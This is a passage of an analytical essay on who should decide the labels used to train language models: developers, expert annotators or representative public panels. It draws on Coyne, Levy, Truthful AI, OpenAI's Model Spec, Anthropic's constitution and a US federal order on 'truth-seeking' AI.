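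Specialists also need to face questions of similar difficulty. Huang notes that a top scientist who attempts only very hard problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. A developer who sends the most difficult cases to its best cardiologist and then ranks everyone by raw accuracy could dismiss the cardiologist.

Specialists' track records are least useful where outcomes are slow. Trials may take years to show whether a new drug prevents strokes, while the AI developer needs labels this month. The developer could test specialists on questions that trials have already resolved, but they may remember the results. It could also judge them by their answers to routine questions, but someone who knows every standard dose may be poor at judging an unfinished trial.

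No outcome will settle some disputes, such as those over how much risk is acceptable. In these disputes, a developer could score specialists' answers only against the opinion of whoever it had already chosen to believe.

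## Dividing authority between developers, experts and the public

A developer that can't fully verify its specialists' answers still has to decide whose answers to train on. It could use its own judgment, the specialists' or the public's, and the best choice for a question about a drug dose may be a poor one for a question about tone. Coyne uses three models of annotation to try to work out who should decide which questions.

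### Three roles for annotators

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. A developer that thinks a label is wrong can overrule it, because the label was only an estimate of what the developer would have said.

In the second role, annotators supply evidence that can give the developer a reason to change its mind. The evidence may be about a fact, such as a drug dose, or a community's views, such as which words most people find offensive.

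The third role Coyne describes is practical authority. Annotators decide what the model will do, much as a legislature decides what the law will be, and the developer should accept their decision even if it thinks they chose badly.

Nobody gets this authority just by being hired to label data. Coyne thinks a group of annotators could have some authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature." One objection is that annotators can't have authority over the company that recruits them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments sometimes create independent agencies to supervise the government itself. The comparison is weaker if the company can drop the panel after a vote it dislikes, since the law usually makes it harder for a government to drop an agency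 for that reason.

Each role calls for a different kind of project:

| Role | Whom to choose | Example of a question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Developer's gold labels, agreement among annotators | Usually a single yes or no |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think this is true?" | Agreement among annotators | A single yes or no may be enough |
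| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | "Do you think most people would find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The percentage who said yes |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

How to check annotators' work depends on what the labels are for. If the annotators represent a divided public, they ought to disagree, and removing those who differ from the majority would defeat the purpose of asking them.

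Coyne's advice for facts needs some changes. He treats gold labels as a sign of extension because he is thinking of labels that the developer writes from its own opinions. A gold label based on clinical trials tests annotators against the facts, so it suits the evidence role at least as well. He also uses Condorcet's reasoning to defend yes-or-no answers to factual questions, but that reasoning fails on questions that most annotators get wrong.

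Some of the roles can't be combined. A developer can't give annotators authority and also dismiss them for disagreeing with the developer. The extension and evidence roles usually conflict too, because annotators can't aim at both the developer's opinion and the truth when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception if the developer wants the labels to be true. The developer should then choose annotators who are good at finding the truth, not people who think like its staff. Most developers presumably want true labels for drug doses, so the exception may cover most factual labels.

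Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

### How Coyne classifies actual projects

Coyne counts InstructGPT as extension, partly because of how OpenAI screened candidates and partly because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences." He also counts two earlier OpenAI projects as extension. In one, from 2020, the researchers defined a good summary "according to our judgments."

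He classifies Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence because Anthropic relied on its workers' own judgment and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd." He also puts DeepMind's project of the same year, by Amelia Glaese and colleagues, in this group because its annotators judged whether a model had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

In "jury learning," which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, software models each annotator separately, and whoever uses it has the authority to decide which groups determine the result and in what proportions. Gordon's team wrote that no classifier can make every user happy, so "we have to make a choice." In another proposal, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues trained a model to give priority to the groups it was serving worst.

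The workers' judgments in Anthropic's project are better described as evidence in some cases than in others. Anthropic chose people who held good conversations with the model. They may be good judges of whether a reply is helpful, but this gives little reason to think they know any pharmacology. Anthropic also had them judge factual claims, although it hadn't selected them for that role.

Coyne describes three ways in which projects go wrong by mixing roles. In one, part of a project undoes the work of another part. Anthropic's researchers, for example, discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel, which diluted the workers' independent judgment with their own. Coyne concedes that these discussions may have been necessary in practice.

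Labels become inconsistent when instructions don't specify whose judgment annotators should apply. OpenAI told its annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." An annotator could reasonably have judged harm by OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

The third problem is misattribution. A company can describe its annotators as independent experts or as representatives of the public while keeping most of the control, which makes it seem less responsible for a harmful answer than it is. If a model recommends 40 milligrams of lisinopril, for instance, the company can't fairly blame annotators it hired without checking whether they knew anything about drugs.

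### Why he wants separate pipelines

Coyne recommends splitting annotation by subject, with a separate process for each. Even helpfulness includes correctness, coherence and length, and no single group is the right judge of all of them.

For the two lisinopril answers, pharmacists could judge the dose, ordinary users could judge how clear each answer is, and the developer could decide how formal the model should sound. The developer has a reasonable claim to decide style because, as Coyne argues, the model is its product and its reputation depends on how the model talks. Most questions of style also have no correct answer that the developer could get wrong.

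Separate pipelines cost more. They also leave someone to decide how much each should count. Suppose pharmacists prefer the correct answer 90% of the time and users prefer the longer one for clarity 80% of the time. Under the reward formula from earlier, the correct answer leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, on accuracy and trails by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, on clarity. If the developer takes a weighted average, with weight w on accuracy, the correct answer wins overall only if:

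2.20w − 1.39(1 − w) > 0

So w, the weight on accuracy, has to be above about 0.39. A developer that gave accuracy a third of the weight would train its model toward the wrong dose, even though the pharmacists it hired had done their job.

Coyne acknowledges this problem and points out that a single pipeline has it too, because one overall rating also weighs accuracy against everything else, though less visibly. He suggests asking which of the three roles should set the weights, but doesn't answer. For drug doses, a developer could avoid weighting by rejecting any answer that the pharmacists mark as dangerously wrong, however clear it is.

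### When neither the developer nor the annotator knows

Coyne assigns drug doses to annotators as evidence, partly because designers have "no epistemic advantage over annotators."

That is a good reason for the developer not to impose its own opinion, but it isn't a reason to believe the annotators, who may know just as little. In the earlier example, an annotator drawn from the pool had a 40% chance of choosing the right dose. A developer who knew this should treat a vote for 40 milligrams as slight evidence against that dose, because an annotator is more likely to vote for it when it is wrong than when it is right.

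Coyne writes elsewhere in the paper that, under the evidence model, developers should choose annotators for their epistemic standing, give priority to those with expertise on difficult questions, and perhaps exclude everyone else. For a question about lisinopril, this means hiring a pharmacologist or a pharmacist. Annotators should be compared with everyone else the developer could have asked, because comparing them only with the developer's own staff leaves out the most important candidates.

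Even then, the developer decides which pharmacologists to hire, which questions to send them and what to do when they disagree.

### Should the public decide whether a model states a disputed fact?

Coyne assigns political controversies to the public. One of his examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, and Coyne acknowledges in his summary table that the question has an objective answer, but he argues that the choice between answering and refusing still raises questions of democratic legitimacy. In the text, however, he writes that such controversies seem to have either no objective fact or one about which people reasonably disagree.

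Who won an election is a matter of fact, which no vote of a representative panel can change. How a widely used model should respond when someone asks who won, or raises another political subject, is a decision about conduct. The public has some claim to take part in that decision, because otherwise a few employees of one company would make a choice that affects millions of voters.

But refusing to answer also affects what people believe. If a model names the winner of every other presidential election but declines to for 2020, a user may well conclude that the 2020 result is in doubt. If a panel decided that models should decline whenever a third of the public disputes a fact, a campaign could remove a true statement from the models' answers by persuading a third of the public that it was false. The rule would do the most damage where false beliefs were most common, because models would decline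 to correct them.

Coyne's own criteria also support the opposite conclusion. He reserves authority for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles. State certifications and court rulings settle who won the 2020 presidential election, so by his test that question falls outside this category, as questions about drug doses do.

A panel has a better claim to set general rules, such as whether a model should volunteer opinions on abortion or help write campaign advertisements. It could also decide how much background a model gives when it states a politically sensitive fact. A developer could treat these decisions as binding without letting the panel require the model to give a false answer or withhold a well-established one. Coyne himself says that annotators' discretion need not be unlimited.

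Anthropic has tried a method called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group helps write the principles and a model applies them. This gives the public a say in the rules without asking it to check individual claims. But it doesn't settle which public to ask. Americans have the best claim to decide how a model discusses American elections, but people everywhere use the same models.

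### Levy's objection

Giving factual questions to experts works only if the developer can tell who the experts are. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that Goldman's five kinds of evidence can't solve this problem in the way Goldman wanted. Levy accepts that people use this evidence and can gain knowledge from it, but he thinks they use it only to extend their existing trust to new people and claims.

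Levy gives the example of television viewers and newspaper readers who meet an unfamiliar expert on climate change. Few of them look into the expert's record. They see a title and an institution, and assume that a news source they already trust has chosen well. Levy thinks both audiences respond rationally to the cues they have, and that one ends up with false beliefs because its source is bad. Checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help an audience that also trusts the wrong institutions to grant them.

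Levy goes through Goldman's list to show that using it without such prior trust takes expertise:

- **Arguments:** A well-prepared speaker for an industry can sound better than a real expert who isn't a skilled debater.
- **Agreement:** Scientists have to rely on each other all the time, and only someone who knows glaciology can tell when glaciologists defer to one another too much for their consensus to count.
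- **Credentials and meta-experts:** Both sides of a long dispute usually have some impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.
- **Interests:** The tobacco industry paid for real research on rare causes of lung cancer. Mainstream scientists also depend on grants, and it takes expertise to see why one kind of funding is corrupting and the other isn't.
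- **Track records:** A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the car needed them.

He compares novices who try to settle such disputes with experts who make confident judgments outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If a virologist isn't qualified to decide whether lockdowns did more good than harm, someone with no training is even less qualified to choose between the epidemiologists and economists who disagree about it.

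The best reply seems to be an appeal to experts' track records. Sometimes a novice can see that an expert was right, as in Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse, and this can give them new grounds for trust. Levy agrees that such cases exist but thinks they are little help in lasting disputes, because if a track record could settle the dispute, people would already have used it.

Most of the questions annotators face aren't publicly disputed. An annotator may not know the starting dose of lisinopril, for example, but there is no long-running controversy over it. On questions like this, a person can often find a reliable source without already trusting the right side of a dispute. They may need that trust first in famous public disputes, such as the one over climate change.

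Some evidence also suggests that people who start with bad sources can do better. The COVID-19 skeptics in Rahman and colleagues' experiment became more accurate after watching AI models debate, though they still got almost a third of the claims wrong. Levy himself notes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, partly because a novice can build on what both sides accept. But the experiment does not show that the skeptics would have chosen better experts on their own.

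Levy's argument implies that a developer who hires doctors still has to rely on trust. A company that trusts medical schools and licensing boards will hire physicians those institutions have approved, and its medical labels will probably be good. But if a company's founders believe that mainstream medicine is corrupt, they could hire physicians who agree with them, find that those physicians support one another, and reject critics as tools of the drug industry. They would have used all the right kinds of evidence and still trained a model on bad advice.

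Judging experts by their track records works better for developers than for most novices, because developers can arrange their own tests. A company that doubts every authority on programming can run the code, and one that doubts every forecaster can wait for the outcomes. To check drug doses, it would have to rely on published trials, and therefore on the people who ran and reviewed them. Skeptical founders could reject the trials too. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if the company published the names of the people it hired and the sources they relied on.

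Levy suggests changing the environment instead of training novices. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and governments developed ways to show who was reliable. He wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that the cues people already follow point to better sources. He also warns that this could give governments, corporations or individuals power they would be tempted to abuse.

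### Outside bodies that would judge AI's truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already proposed arrangements of this kind for AI in *Truthful AI* (2021). They wanted a standard against "negligent falsehoods," statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. Applying this standard doesn't require proof that a system meant to deceive anyone.

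They suggested two kinds of institution. One would test systems before release and certify those that met the standard. The other would examine individual statements after release, somewhat as a court does, and decide whether they violated the standard. An answer that wrongly recommended 40 milligrams as the usual starting dose of lisinopril would be an easy case, since a model could be expected to know what the prescribing information recommends. A forecast that a new drug will be safe might prove false without being negligent.

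Such a body would answer part of Levy's objection. A company that distrusted mainstream medicine could no longer rely on its own experts to judge its model. But someone would have to choose the body's experts, which would raise the same problem with much more at stake, because a certifier's mistake could affect every model it certifies rather than just one developer's models.

Evans and colleagues were particularly concerned that political interests could capture these institutions and use truthfulness standards for censorship and propaganda. A government could do this without ordering any lies, by appointing people who would rule that inconvenient statements were negligent. Companies would then train their models to avoid making those statements. Early standards could also set a precedent for a time when AI systems might produce far more of what people read.

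Several competing certifiers would be harder to capture than one, although companies might then look for the most lenient. Publishing the reasons for each decision would also help, as it does on Wikipedia, because outsiders could see whether a certifier treated similar claims alike. A certifier that ruled only on clear errors would have less power to abuse than one that ruled on every disputed claim.

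### What the developers' own rules require

For the most part, OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than an outside body, write the rules on truthfulness for ChatGPT and Claude and judge whether the models follow them.

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. It intended the first version, introduced in 2024, as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who worked on RLHF, which is extension in Coyne's sense. That version included the rule "Assume an objective point of view." The 2025 version kept the rule and asked models to describe significant views fairly and give more weight to well-supported ones, much like Wikipedia's principle of due weight. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

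In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The foundation, though, is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build on its models direct them within those limits, and users direct them within the limits set by both.

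Users have practical authority on some questions. They can still explicitly override principles that OpenAI places at the "user level" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, these principles included taking an objective point of view (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A student could therefore ask for a one-sided essay to practice for a debate. This seems reasonable because the student knows the essay is one-sided, but someone who reads it later may not.

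Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters especially for contested facts, because people disagree about which claims are uncertain, even though nearly everyone agrees that a model should be truthful and admit uncertainty.

OpenAI decides whether its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Because the rules are public, outsiders can also run tests and report failures, but they can't make OpenAI correct them. *SpecEval* (2025) compares models' behavior with their developers' published rules, using other models as judges.

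Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives Claude more room to judge for itself. Under it, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. On political subjects, it should generally present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But it should avoid false balance and plainly state what the evidence clearly shows, such as that the Earth is round, even if some people won't like it.

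An expert consensus is therefore strong evidence for Claude but not conclusive. This could help when an official body is slow to correct a mistake, and current models can often draw on more knowledge than any one specialist has. The risk is that a model's idea of sound reasoning comes from its training. Levy's objection applies here too. A model trained mostly on bad medical advice might sincerely judge the standard dose of a drug to be wrong.

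Anthropic decides whether Claude follows the constitution, but it delegates many of the individual judgments to Claude, which ranks possible responses to produce training data. In Coyne's analysis of this general method, a company extends its judgment by writing the principles, and the model then supplies evidence from its training text about what those principles mean in a particular case.

### The US government's "truth-seeking" requirement

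In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," that sets two principles for the models the US government buys. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance for carrying it out in December. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), quotes the two principles.

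"Truth-seeking" requires language models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

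Neither principle specifies whose account of history or science counts as accurate. Each agency decides whether a model complies, mostly from the seller's documents. It must ask for at least the rules on acceptable use, a description of the model, materials for users, and a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles. It can also ask how training affected factual accuracy, how the model handles contradictory information, what the company's own bias tests found, and whether the company changed the model to comply with any other government's regulations.

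Most agency buyers know little about AI or the subjects its answers cover, and they have to rely on evidence from a company that wants to make a sale. That evidence may show that the company tested its model carefully, but not whether a particular answer about a vaccine or a historical event is true. An agency that receives a complaint about such an answer still has to decide whom to believe.

The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) says agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. Under Vought's guidance, agencies should write contracts that allow termination if a company refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified. A company could challenge a termination through the usual process for government contract disputes, so a judge might have to decide whether an answer was truthful enough.

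This arrangement has some of the risk of capture that worried Evans and colleagues. Political appointees run the agencies, and the order's title names the kind of bias the administration had in mind. Officials who rejected a well-supported scientific finding could treat an answer that stated it as ideological. A company with large federal contracts might then adjust its model before anyone complained, and if it sells the same model to everyone, the change would reach the public too.

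The guidance, however, covers only what companies sell to agencies. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practical. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. It doesn't require agencies to publish their reasons for finding an answer untruthful, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the agency or the model was right.
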